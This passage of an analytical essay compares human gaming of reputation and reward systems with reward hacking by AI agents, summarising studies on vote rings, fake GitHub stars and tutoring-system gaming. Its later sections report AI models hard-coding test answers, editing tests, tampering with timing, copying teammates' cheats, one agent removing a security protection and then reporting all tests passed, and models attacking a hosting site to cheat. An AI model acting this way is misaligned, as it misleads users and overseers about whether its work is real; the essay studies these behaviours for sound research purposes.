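### Taking points back

Platforms can also make points cancel out. If a voter withdraws an upvote on Stack Overflow, the post's author loses the 10 points, so repeatedly voting and withdrawing the vote earns nothing. These points behave like a potential because they depend on which votes currently stand, not on how often people have changed them.

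On Wikipedia, adding a space and then removing it leaves the article unchanged but adds two edits to the user's total, so 250 such pairs reach the 500-edit threshold. As with the bicycle, repeatedly returning to the same state keeps raising the total. Counting only edits that still stand would close this loophole, but it would also penalize good editors whose work others later rewrite.

Most human farming, however, doesn't involve undoing anything. If someone makes trivial edits to 500 different posts and nobody reverts them, a rule about undone actions never applies. The site needs to award fewer points for edits that add little, or fewer for each additional edit. A lifetime limit of 1,000 points is a crude way to do the second, because the 501st edit earns nothing even if it is good.

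Duolingo could in principle award points for increases in what a learner knows, so that repeating an easy lesson would earn almost nothing. The app would then have to measure knowledge and take points away when it fell. Otherwise, a learner could fail a test on purpose, pass it, and collect the same points again. Taking XP away from learners who forget material would probably drive some of them off the app, though the designers of an AI agent don't have to worry about it quitting. Giving fewer points for repeated lessons is cruder, but it only requires counting how often a learner repeats each one.

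### How close the match is

A reward loop works the same way as farming points through trivial edits or Wikipedia edits. In both cases, the grader counts actions without checking what they add, and the exploit takes only time. Scoring changes that limit it in one case also limit it in the other. This is a closer match than racing or steering.

Farming for a place on a leaderboard only partly resembles an agent's looping, because an agent will loop without a rival to beat. Closing Kirorank removed the reason to run pointless agents, and many Duolingo users asked for a way to switch the leagues off. People can also get tired of farming or remember that they wanted to learn a language. An agent trained only on the score has no such reason to stop, so its designers have to get the scoring right.

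## Vote rings, fake accounts and copied cheats

A user can farm points alone, but upvotes have to come from other accounts. Some users form vote rings, agreeing to upvote one another, and others open several accounts and vote for themselves. Cheating can also spread without any arrangement, when people see a trick work and copy it. A site can break up a ring by tracing the links between its members, but people who only copied the same trick may have no such links.

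### Collusion on Stack Overflow

Most of what outsiders know about collusion on Stack Overflow comes from users' complaints. In March 2018, Mazloomzadeh and colleagues searched for "voting ring" and found 8,551 forum posts. They read a random sample of 1,697, of which only 74 described a particular kind of fraud. Vote rings came up most often, though the search term made that likely.

In the simplest ring, one member asks a question, the others answer it, and everyone upvotes everyone else. Under current rules, a ring of five can earn each member 40 points from one thread. One forum post describes dozens of accounts, apparently belonging to students at one university, that posted terrible questions, answered them with mostly plagiarised text and voted for each other. New accounts used to need 15 points to upvote, but an accepted answer earns 15, so members could first accept each other's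 answers to gain the right to vote. Other rings spread their votes over many threads.

Friends can also pass points to each other through bounties. One user complained that they had answered a question on the day its bounty appeared and heard nothing for five days. Then, hours before the deadline, a new account posted nearly the same code with a few names changed, and the asker accepted that answer within minutes.

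A bounty only transfers existing points, but it can still give the recipient new privileges because those depend on point thresholds. If someone with 50,000 points awards a 500-point bounty to a friend with 2,600, the friend passes 3,000 and can vote to close questions. Another forum post describes a high-reputation user who placed bounties on three questions to help someone reach moderation privileges.

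A ring could also earn one of its members the Reversal badge, which rewards an answer that scores at least 20 on a question that scores −5 or lower. One member would ask a question, others would vote it down, and another would answer it and collect the upvotes. The asker would lose only 10 points from five downvotes. But an account can vote only once on a post, so without help from outsiders the ring would need at least 20 accounts besides the answerer's. There is little evidence that rings do this. The complaint that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues quote is about people upvoting answers to awful questions, with no mention of an arrangement between them.

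These schemes and trivial edits raise the perpetrators' own reputation. The early version of the study also lists revenge voting and closing rings, which lower someone else's, for a total of six kinds of fraud. The published version, *Reputation Gaming in Crowd Technical Knowledge Sharing* (Mazloomzadeh, Uddin and colleagues, 2024), counts four kinds, and its abstract names only vote rings. The four may be the ones that raise the perpetrators' reputation, which the early version already grouped together.

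### Pulling others down

In revenge voting, a user downvotes someone's posts to retaliate, perhaps because that person flagged one of the user's own posts. A closing ring is a group that works together to get someone's questions closed. One forum poster was sure that such rings exist but not sure that they are malicious. The site wants experienced users to close bad questions, so people who often close the same ones may just have similar standards.

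Revenge voting is gaming only when people compete for position, because otherwise it earns the voter nothing. For example, a user who downvotes a rival's answer to the same question loses 1 point but may move her own answer above it.

Trained agents have learned a similar kind of sabotage. In 2017, Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind trained two agents to collect apples in a simple video game. Each agent could fire a beam that temporarily removed the other from the game. Firing earned no reward, but it left the shooter alone with the apples, and agents learned to fire more when apples were scarce. The researchers had built the beam into the game to study conflict, so the agents weren't exploiting a mistake, but they had the same incentive as the user who votes down a rival. That incentive disappears if an agent's reward doesn't depend on what its rivals do.

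### Finding a ring in public data

Stack Overflow doesn't publish who voted for whom, so Mazloomzadeh and colleagues looked at who answered whom. They took every pair of users who had each answered at least one of the other's questions, which gave them 21,072 users and about 50,000 answers. They built a graph with users as points and each answer as a link between the asker and the answerer. They labeled each link with how long the answer took and whether the asker accepted it.

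They divided the graph into communities using a measure called modularity:

$$Q=\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j}\Big[A_{ij}-\frac{k_i k_j}{2m}\Big]\,\delta(c_i,c_j)$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the number of links between users $i$ and $j$, $k_i$ is user $i$'s total number of links, and $m$ is the number of links in the whole graph. The fraction $k_ik_j/2m$ is roughly how many links the two users would share by chance, given their totals. The last factor is 1 if they are in the same community and 0 otherwise, so $Q$ is high when users in the same community interact much more than chance would predict.

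Suppose four users form two pairs, and each pair has exchanged four answers. $Q$ is 0.5 if each pair is a community, 0 if all four users are in one community, and −0.25 if each user is alone. The researchers used the Louvain algorithm, which starts with every user alone and keeps moving users into neighbouring communities as long as this raises $Q$. In this example, it would find the two pairs.

Close communities can be innocent, since specialists in an obscure programming language may answer each other's questions for years. The researchers therefore looked for communities with no links to anyone outside, at least eight answers among their members, and every answer given within 24 hours. That left 37 communities with 111 users. Shortening the limit to one hour left only three communities. Other versions of the test looked for communities where askers had accepted every answer, or where questions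 were nearly identical.

A separate method flagged users whose reputation had risen unusually fast. The average active user gained about 15 points between two quarterly copies of the site's data, while the strictest version of the method flagged users who had gained nearly 2,000.

### What it means to have lost points

The researchers then checked the flagged users' reputation histories for points the site had taken away because it had removed a voter's account or reversed votes. In their summary, 60 to 80 percent of flagged users had lost points this way. The figure was 73 percent for communities that answered within 24 hours, 41 to 62 percent for communities with similar posts, and 61 to 87 percent for users who had risen fast.

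Losing points this way doesn't prove fraud. A user loses points when someone who upvoted her deletes their account, even by choice. An admirer who upvotes a dozen of her answers in one sitting can also trigger the site's automatic reversal of serial votes. Popular users are especially likely to lose some points eventually. If 1,000 people have upvoted a user and each has a 0.2 percent chance of deleting their account, there is an 86 percent chance that at least one will.

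This probably explains much of the result for fast risers. Those who had lost points lost an average of 147, less than 1 percent of their average reputation of 19,190. The result for isolated communities is more convincing, because members who had lost points lost an average of 260, about 5 percent of their average reputation of 5,501.

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues also report that only 7 percent of a comparison group had lost points. But they checked that group's records for one three-month period, whereas they downloaded the flagged users' entire histories, so comparing the two figures exaggerates the difference between the groups.

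The study can't show how common vote rings are. Stack Overflow deletes the accounts of users it bans, so the worst offenders are missing from the data. The graph also looks the same whether two friends are voting for each other or one person is using two accounts.

### Buying stars on GitHub

GitHub, the main site where programmers share code, lets users star projects they like. Programmers look at star counts when choosing software, and some investors do when judging start-ups. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) reports a search of public records from July 2019 to December 2024 that found 6.0 million suspected fake stars on 18,617 projects, about 2 percent of the 326 million stars in the data.

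Merchants usually sell stars in batches of 50 or 100. Some programmers use exchange sites to star one another's projects, forming a vote ring. Others offer gifts to people who star their project. He et al. count all of these stars as fake because none reflects real interest in the project.

Their detection method relies on constraints that merchants can't easily avoid. If a merchant uses each account once and throws it away, the account stars one project, does at most one other thing there on the same day, and then becomes inactive. If he reuses accounts, the quick delivery he promised customers means that the same group of accounts stars one project after another within short periods. A real newcomer who loses interest in GitHub looks just like a throwaway account, so the researchers ignored projects with fewer than 50 suspicious stars.

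The method found 81 percent of the projects and 76 percent of the accounts in a malware campaign that others had already confirmed. But merchants' accounts also star popular projects to look normal, so the owner of a project with some fake stars may be innocent.

Most of the fake stars promoted short-lived projects designed to trick people into running malware. One such project had 111 stars, of which at least 109 looked fake, and its code stole cryptocurrency. For the other projects, buying stars attracted real attention for less than two months and then became a liability. Fake stars are therefore more useful for short-lived scams than for companies seeking long-term users.

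### Who could be an agent's accomplice?

A vote ring needs voters who want something in return. Graders in AI training, such as test suites and reward models, usually receive no reward themselves. Collusion becomes possible when the grader is an agent whose reward depends on the agents it grades.

Learning algorithms can reach something like an agreement without communicating. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues had simple algorithms repeatedly set prices against the same rivals in a simulated market. They learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish undercutting with a temporary price war. A vote ring can work the same way if members stop voting for anyone who stops voting for them. Agents that repeatedly rate one another, and are rewarded for the ratings they receive, might learn to do this too. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that 97.3 percent of comments on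 Moltbook have no upvotes, so the agents deployed there don't seem to be trying this yet.

Some AI judges favour their own model's answers. When Zheng and colleagues compared AI judges with people in 2023, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 percent higher than people gave them, and Anthropic's Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate about 25 percent higher. GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. The researchers thought they had too little data to be sure of the bias. In 2024, Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could pick out their own summaries more often than chance. Training a model to recognise its own writing better also strengthened its preference for that writing.

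A judge model that gives higher scores to answers in its own style is closer to a voter with the same bias than to a member of a vote ring, because it has no agreement with the model it scores and gains nothing from the result. A model trained on those scores will still pick up that style. Developers can reduce the problem by using judges from several unrelated model families. Searching for reciprocal votes, as a site would to find a ring, would not help.

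### Fake reviews of AI agents

ERC-8004 is a system of public registries where AI agents that have never dealt with each other can look up each other's identities and ratings. It launched on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026 and on two others within days. Owners may not rate their own agents, but the rule only covers their known accounts, so an owner can get around it by opening a new wallet and putting a little money in it.

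In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) traced the source of the first money in each reviewer's wallet and flagged groups of reviewers who shared a source.

| To 13 May 2026 | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Share of reviewers flagged as fake | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of rated agents with no ratings left after removing those from flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
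| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

On each blockchain, at least 98.7 percent of ratings came with no evidence that the reviewer had paid the agent or given it a task.

A single rating can be enough to change an agent's reputation. If buyers use a plain average, an attacker who wants to move an agent with $n$ ratings from an average of $m$ to a target of $\tau$ has to submit one rating of

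$$(n+1)\tau-nm$$

If an agent has ten ratings that average 60, one rating of 390 raises the average to 90, and the registry accepts much larger values. If buyers ignored ratings above 100, the attacker would need 30 perfect ratings to reach the same average, which would cost about eight cents on Base. The protocol's designers warn against unfiltered averages and expect other services to screen reviewers. Xiong and colleagues found that this screening layer did not yet exist.

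An attacker can use the same method to lower a competitor's score. On BNB Smart Chain, 154 agents had ratings from both flagged and unflagged reviewers, and the flagged ratings lowered the median agent's score by 9.1 points. That could be sabotage, but most ratings on that blockchain fell between 70 and 80, so reviewers who gave everyone much the same score would also have lowered the scores of well-rated agents.

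Wallets funded by the same source don't always belong to one person, since a company might pay the start-up costs of many independent users. But in the largest groups, the wallets moved from agent to agent giving the same scores with the same labels, which suggests automation.

None of this shows that AI agents decided to fake reviews. The blockchain records what each wallet did, but not whether a person, a simple script or an AI agent controlled it. Many of the rated "agents" may not have been agents either, since only 3 to 15 percent of registered agents, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration that listed a service. People are probably behind much of the activity, as they are on GitHub.

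Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026), in *AgentValve*, propose limiting what fake accounts can gain instead of trying to detect them all. In their design, each agent sets an amount of money up to which it trusts another, and payments can only travel along chains of that trust. If honest agents have extended a total of $20 of trust to a fraudster's accounts, he can have at most $20 of honest agents' money at risk at any time, however many accounts he opens and however much they trust each other. The limit held in simulated attacks with up to 10,000 fake identities, and it would apply equally to people and AI agents.

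### Cheats that agents copy

There is much better evidence that agents copy cheats they have seen. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments, mostly with OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, and fixed the design and analysis of each in advance. Agents received programming problems where one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code specially for the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Agents therefore cheated if they made the faulty test pass.

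When Vaid had agents work alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a file showing each teammate's code and whether the system had accepted it. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33 percent cheated. Of the agents that later saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated.

The rise from 7 to 94 percent has more than one cause. The team instructions said the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. When he removed it from the instructions of team agents with an empty file, only 4 of 68 did. Many agents therefore cheated once they knew how the grader worked, without seeing another agent cheat.

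A better estimate of the effect of copying comes from an experiment that varied only the number of accepted cheats in the file.

| Share of agents that cheated | No cheats in the file | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

An agent that sees a cheat accepted learns a method that works and gets a sign that the system permits it. The method alone has some effect, since 12 of 60 lone agents cheated when Vaid showed them a working cheat without saying where it came from, compared with 4 of 60 that saw no cheat. Permission also matters. Cheating fell from 96 to 68 percent when agents were also told, in one line, that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a teammate's cheat and penalised the teammate.

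Agents often copied cheats that the system had rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats still cheated. In other experiments, most agents copied a cheat marked as rejected. One reason may be that agents could run the visible tests themselves and see that the rejected method passed.

Warnings from honest teammates worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. When the file didn't show whether the system had accepted one, a chat message that named the faulty test and the rule reduced the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. When the file showed that the system had accepted the cheat, 82 percent cheated despite a warning.

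Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Each agent could see the code of six neighbours, without labels. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the others. On another problem, no agent cheated in 3,055 submissions. Whether a cheat spreads evidently depends a lot on the task.

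The cheating carried over to new problems, but mainly within a single conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem, 70 percent cheated on the next, even though its file was empty, compared with 32 percent of agents that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 percent. Vaid never changed the models' parameters, so the effect came from what the agents had read.

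### Models that don't copy

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. It had evidently identified the problem, so a failure to work out the cheat can't explain its honesty.

This doesn't establish that Anthropic's models are generally less likely to copy. According to Vaid, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied reward hacks from teammates' code far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The two studies tested different models on different tasks, and Hu and colleagues had first induced one agent to cheat. They also point out that a model may rarely copy a cheat because it finds the cheat hard to carry out. Both rankings could be right under the conditions tested, and a developer choosing a model for a team would need to test it on that team's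 work.

### People who see a rule broken

People also break rules more when they see evidence that others have. In 2008, Kees Keizer and colleagues attached flyers to bicycles parked in a Dutch alley. When the wall was clean, 33 percent of cyclists dropped the flyer on the ground. When the wall had graffiti beside a sign forbidding it, 69 percent did. The cyclists already knew how to litter, so the effect must have come from what the graffiti suggested about the place. Vaid's agents got a method as well as evidence that others had broken the rules, which may be one reason they responded so strongly.

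People don't always copy a single bad example. In 1990, Robert Cialdini and colleagues had someone drop litter in front of people in a car park. This raised the share who littered from 32 to 54 percent when the ground was already littered, but lowered it from 14 to 6 percent when the ground was clean, perhaps because a single piece of litter drew attention to how clean the place was. In Vaid's experiment, by contrast, a single accepted cheat made all three models in the table cheat much more.

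People who collect points imitate each other too, like the Duolingo users who joined in what they took to be general cheating.

### The verdict on each

No one has demonstrated a counterpart to collusion by agreement in trained agents. Calvano's pricing algorithms suggest that agents could learn it if they repeatedly graded each other and earned reward from the grades, so developers who set up training this way should look for it. A judge's preference for its own style is a different weakness and needs a different remedy.

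Using many fake accounts has no demonstrated counterpart in reward hacking either. The ERC-8004 reviews are an example of a familiar human strategy in a market built for AI agents. An AI agent could open wallets as easily as a person can, and at these prices cost would hardly limit either.

People and agents are both more willing to break a rule when they see that others have done so successfully. The parallel is only partial, because a Duolingo user could always climb the leaderboard honestly, if more slowly, while Vaid's agents had no honest way to pass the test. Rejecting cheats did too little to stop agents from copying them. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, which would keep most cheats from appearing as successes. He leaves open whether removing rejected cheats from the shared file would stop the rest.

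## Faking the evidence that earns the points

Vaid's agents cheated by making a test pass without writing a correct program. People do something similar when they check in on an app at a café they never entered. Both fake the evidence by producing the signal that earns the reward without the event it stands for. In farming, the rewarded action does happen. Even a trivial edit, such as adding a comma, changes the post. A site can discourage farming by giving fewer points for repeated actions, but it can stop faking only by finding out whether the event took place.

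### False check-ins and rocking phones

Foursquare, an app that launched in 2009, awarded points and badges for checking in at bars, shops and other places, and named each place's most frequent visitor its "mayor". At first the app did not verify users' locations, so people could become mayors of places they had never visited. In 2010 the company began comparing check-ins with the phone's location and withholding rewards when the two were too far apart. A year later, Wenbo He, Xue Liu and Mai Ren showed that a phone reporting false coordinates could pass this check.

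In 2013, Zengbin Zhang and colleagues compared people's check-ins with GPS records from their phones and found that most check-ins were forged or superfluous. The superfluous ones include check-ins at several neighbouring places during one visit, which is closer to farming than to faking, so the share of fakes must be lower.

Players of location games such as Pokémon Go also give their phones false coordinates, so that they can catch creatures in distant cities from home. Step counters are even easier to fool, because they infer steps from movement. Some insurers and employers reward people for walking. In 2015 the artists Tega Brain and Surya Mattu showed that a fitness tracker strapped to a metronome or a power drill would record the motion as exercise. Sellers in China offer motorised cradles that rock a phone to add steps. These products suggest that some people want to fake their steps,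 but they don't show how many do.

Hadi Mogavi and colleagues describe bots that fake learning in the same way. A bot completes Duolingo exercises without anyone practising, whereas a learner who farms easy lessons at least does the exercises.

### Getting the answer out of a tutor

The best evidence about people comes from schools. Tutoring software sets problems one step at a time, checks each answer and offers hints. A right answer is supposed to mean that the student worked out the step. In *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (2004), Baker, Corbett and colleagues described two ways to get the right answer without working it out. A student can keep asking for hints until the software gives the answer, or rapidly try every option until one is right. They call this "gaming the system" and distinguish it from cheating because it exploits loopholes without breaking the software's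 rules.

Observers watched 70 students, aged about 12 to 14, during a two-lesson unit on scatterplots. They watched one student at a time for 20 seconds, in an order fixed before the lesson, while appearing to look at someone else. In 563 observations, about eight per student, gaming took up 3 percent of the time. The observers saw 24 percent of the students do it at least once.

Students who gamed more did worse on a test afterwards (a correlation of −0.38), and the link was almost as strong after the researchers allowed for earlier knowledge and general achievement (−0.34). Chatting, staring into space and reading magazines had no significant link with the results, so lost time doesn't seem to explain why students who gamed more did worse.

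The students who gamed also knew less to begin with. The eight who gamed most averaged 8 percent on a test before the lessons, while students never seen gaming averaged 49 percent. So it is fairer to compare the eight with the 24 non-gamers who scored as low on that first test. After the lessons, those non-gamers averaged 68 percent and the eight gamers averaged 44 percent. With so few gamers, the gap could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

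The measure of who gamed is also rough. Three percent of 563 observations is about 17, and the observers saw 17 students gaming, so they probably saw most of those students do it only once. At eight observations per student, one sighting was enough to exceed the 10 percent that defined a frequent gamer. The eight frequent gamers may therefore have differed little from the other nine. Such random error usually weakens a correlation, though, so the true correlation with learning could be stronger than −0.38.

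Baker's retrospective, *Gaming the System*, explains that the team set out to study off-task behaviour, so they weren't looking for this result. But testing several behaviours at once makes it more likely that one will stand out by luck. Later work found gaming elsewhere, and according to *Why students engage in gaming the system behavior in interactive learning environments*, 10 to 40 percent of students game at least some of the time across the systems studied. The contrast with other distractions has held up less well. *Modeling and Understanding Students' Off-Task Behavior* cites a later meta-analysis by the same group that did find a significant link between off-task behaviour and poorer learning.

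Observers can't watch every student, so researchers also trained programs to recognise gaming in the software's logs. In another 2004 paper, Baker, Corbett and Koedinger presented a model that detects the kind of gaming associated with poor learning. In *An Analysis of the Differences in the Frequency of Students' Disengagement* (2010), Baker and Gowda applied such detectors to geometry students at an urban, a rural and a suburban high school.

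### Code that passes without working

A coding agent can take answers from its grader too. Suppose it has to write a program that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and the tests try 0, 10 and 100 degrees. Instead of using the formula, it can list the answers for those three inputs: 32, 50 and 212. The program then passes every test but fails on other inputs, such as 20 degrees. This is called hard-coding the answers, or special-casing. An agent with permission to edit the tests can also change them to accept a wrong program.

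METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that several models altered tests or scoring code, or took the answers that the grader used to check their work. When METR asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program, o3 returned a result that the scoring system had already computed. It also tampered with the timing so that the program seemed to run almost instantly.

An early version of o3 did this kind of thing in 0.7 percent of runs on HCAST, a large collection of software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, or about 30 percent of runs. On RE-Bench the model could see the entire scoring function, and METR thinks this may have made exploits easier to find and given it the idea of using them. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder. Both rates are probably too low, because METR's two methods of finding suspicious runs each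 missed cases that the other caught.

o3 could often recognise what it was doing. METR asked it ten times whether one of its plans followed the user's intentions, and it answered no every time. On some other tasks, it reliably judged its exploits to be acceptable.

### Tests that no correct program can pass

It can be hard to tell a clever solution from a cheat. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this difficulty by changing the tests in existing coding problems to contradict the task description, so that every pass counts as a cheat. In the "one-off" version, one expected answer is wrong, as in Vaid's experiments. In the "conflicting" version, two tests require different answers to the same question.

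GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of the one-off tasks and 54 percent of the conflicting tasks built from SWE-bench, which uses large software projects. It cheated on 2.9 percent of the one-off tasks built from LiveCodeBench, which uses short self-contained problems. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Anthropic's Claude models mostly edited the tests, which the instructions forbade, while OpenAI's models used a wider mix of methods, including special-casing.

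A newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did no better on similar tasks. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) reports that it cheated on 81 percent of SWE-bench tasks altered in the same style. The figure isn't directly comparable with GPT-5's because Biyani and Dvijotham made their own alterations. To pass a corrupted test, one agent in the study removed a security protection it had been asked to preserve, then reported that all the tests passed.

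The original benchmark has some faults. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) found that the benchmark's alterations had broken the test files in 54 of its 348 one-off SWE-bench tasks and 66 of its 348 conflicting ones, and that some of these files no longer ran. This probably distorts the published rates, but it isn't clear in which direction. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) also point out in *CheatBench* that an agent given contradictory tests may repair them and tell the user, which is closer to helping than to cheating.

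### Cheating when honest work is possible

Other benchmarks, including Thaman's, offer agents a shortcut on tasks they could do honestly. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) planted exploits so that software could automatically log a hack whenever a model used one. It put 21 text games inside a simulated file system containing exploits such as the solution to a puzzle or buggy game code. However, just opening the solution file counted as a hack, even though a model might do that out of curiosity and the instructions didn't forbid opening files. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) has since extended the method to 89 coding environments.

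Phan and colleagues tried harder to make the expectations clear. In one of their tasks, an agent has to design a protein so that a manager can assess the agent's abilities, and it can find a clue to where a colleague's designs are. Finding the clue is allowed, but reading the designs counts as cheating. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at the colleague's file, then opened it in its next action.

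| Benchmark | What counts | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thaman | Any of six kinds of exploit, on standard tasks | 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5) | 13.9% (DeepSeek-R1-Zero) |
| Roth and colleagues | Using a planted exploit at least once in three games | 8.5% (GPT-5.4) | 28.5% (Grok 4.1 Fast) |
| Phan and colleagues | Attempting to cheat, averaged over ten kinds of task | 11% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 78% (Grok 4.7) |

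These rates don't form a trend, because each benchmark used different tasks and a different definition. One of Phan and colleagues' ten categories, for example, measures flattery, which isn't faking. A single average can also hide large differences between types of task. GPT-6 Sol cheated on 95 percent of the mathematical research tasks in CheatBench and on none of the software engineering tasks, so a developer who tested it only on the latter would have found no cheating.

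Whether newer models cheat more is disputed. Phan and colleagues found that earlier models cheated less on matched tasks, even when they discovered an opportunity. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the evidence on capability and hacking as mixed, since more capable models hacked less on one benchmark. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that every model it has tested for cheating attempted it.

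The cheating also makes it harder to measure what models can do. METR estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating. The higher figure counts cheats as successes. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* quotes METR as saying it considered none of the numbers robust.

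### Harder tasks, more faking

Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks without changing the available exploits. Successful honest runs on these needed a median of 23 tool calls, up from 12. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models, with o3's going from 11.8 to 19.6 percent. The rates for the two Claude models that had not exploited the original tasks rose to 1.8 and 1.2 percent, although neither increase is large enough on its own to be sure of. Roth and colleagues made three puzzles harder, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle, and hacking increased for most of the models they tested.

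This fits the evidence from schools. The eight students who gamed most had all scored 17 percent or lower on the first test. Baker and colleagues suggest that students may game on the steps they find hardest, though the researchers couldn't rule out that these students generally cared more about finishing than learning.

Hacking also tends to recur. Roth and colleagues had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row with memory of the earlier games. Once a model had hacked, it almost always hacked again. They call this "addictive". A simpler explanation is that the first hack shows the model where the solution is, so hacking again takes less effort than playing. The experiment used only Wordle, and two other models never hacked in it.

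### How training teaches an agent to fake

DeepSeek's V3 and R1-Zero share the same underlying model. Thaman found that V3, which was trained mainly on examples, used exploits 0.6 percent of the time, while R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning, used them 13.9 percent of the time. Their training also differed in other ways, so this is only suggestive evidence that reinforcement learning caused the difference.

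In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test on small models. Each problem gave the model some numbers to combine into a target. For example, given 2, 3 and 7 and a target of 27, it could answer (2 + 7) × 3. But the model could also edit both the file that set the problem and the file that checked the answer. It could write 2 + 3 + 7 and change the target to 12, or make the check accept any answer. Training rewarded whatever passed the check, while the researchers compared each answer with the original problem.

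Only two of eight models learned to cheat from this reward alone. The researchers then gave the others about 15,600 worked solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini before the same training. They had kept every solution that passed the check, including cheats, which made up 1.2 percent of the total. By the end, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B cheated on 96 percent of problems, while Meta's Llama 3.1-8B still hardly cheated.

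Qwen2.5-7B seems to have learned a method of cheating from the examples, as well as a tendency to cheat. When it cheated, it almost always rewrote the check. A smaller Qwen model that had discovered cheating without examples changed the target instead.

### Hint abuse and hard-coded answers

Students who abuse hints get the answer from the grader, and so do agents that hard-code answers. A tutor gives the answer in the last hint or confirms a guess, and a visible test contains the expected output. Hints and visible tests also have honest uses. Many students with little knowledge learn from hints, as Baker and colleagues note, and programmers read tests to find out what a program should do. Hiding either one therefore hinders honest work too. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, agents almost stopped cheating, but they also solved fewer of the original problems.

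Feedback makes both strategies easier. If a question has four options, a student who tries them one by one needs 2.5 attempts on average. When Zhong and colleagues let agents submit up to ten times and told them which tests had failed, the average cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks rose to 38 percent, from 33 percent with a single submission.

Tutoring software has one advantage over an ordinary test suite, because it records how the student reached the answer. Many of these programs count an answer as evidence of a skill only if the student's first attempt is right. A student who guesses among four options gets about a quarter of questions right on the first attempt, so the software keeps setting more problems. A patient student can still get through by guessing, since the software eventually runs out of new problems and teachers sometimes move slow students on. A test suite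 usually records only whether the program passed, so a program with hard-coded answers gets full marks immediately.

A student's answers matter only as a way to learn, so the harm from gaming them shows up in a later test. But an agent's program is itself the product, and a hard-coded one fails when someone gives it a new input.

### Writing to the grader

Most users can only send information to a grader. A Foursquare user can report a false location and a student can enter a guessed answer, but neither can change the rule for choosing a mayor or the tutor's answer key. Coding agents can often change the standard as well as the evidence, because programmers normally have permission to edit their project's tests. Making the tests read-only prevents this, but an agent can still hard-code the outputs the tests expect.

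Agents may go further when they don't have access to the answers. Rogero describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests they had been given.

Something besides lack of access may also hold people back. METR paid human professionals to attempt its tasks and gave them a financial incentive to score highly, yet it knows of only one who hacked a task the way the models do. However, the professionals also had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them.

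### Which cases match

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's invented accuracy figures are fully analogous to false check-ins. In both cases, something is reported that never happened, and the grader checks only the report. Independent evidence shows that the reports are false.

Rocking a phone to fake steps has a parallel in reward hacking. In an experiment published in 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using the judgments of people who watched it on video. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, so that it only seemed to be holding it. A second camera angle would have revealed this, just as a heart-rate reading would reveal a fitness tracker attached to a drill.

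Hint abuse and hard-coded answers also match fully, even though the tutor keeps better records. Both exploit the same gap, depend on a grader that reveals the answers, and fail on new questions.

Test tampering has no equivalent among ordinary users of these apps. The nearest human case is an insider who alters the records, such as an employee with database access. Platforms can usually assume their users lack that access, but developers have to deliberately take it away from an agent.

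## Changing the rules that award points

Platforms often respond to gaming by changing what earns points. They can limit how much a user earns, remove a measure, reward only work that somebody accepts, change what people see, or block a particular trick. AI developers have a version of each remedy, but some that work on people have much less effect on a trained agent.

### Daily caps

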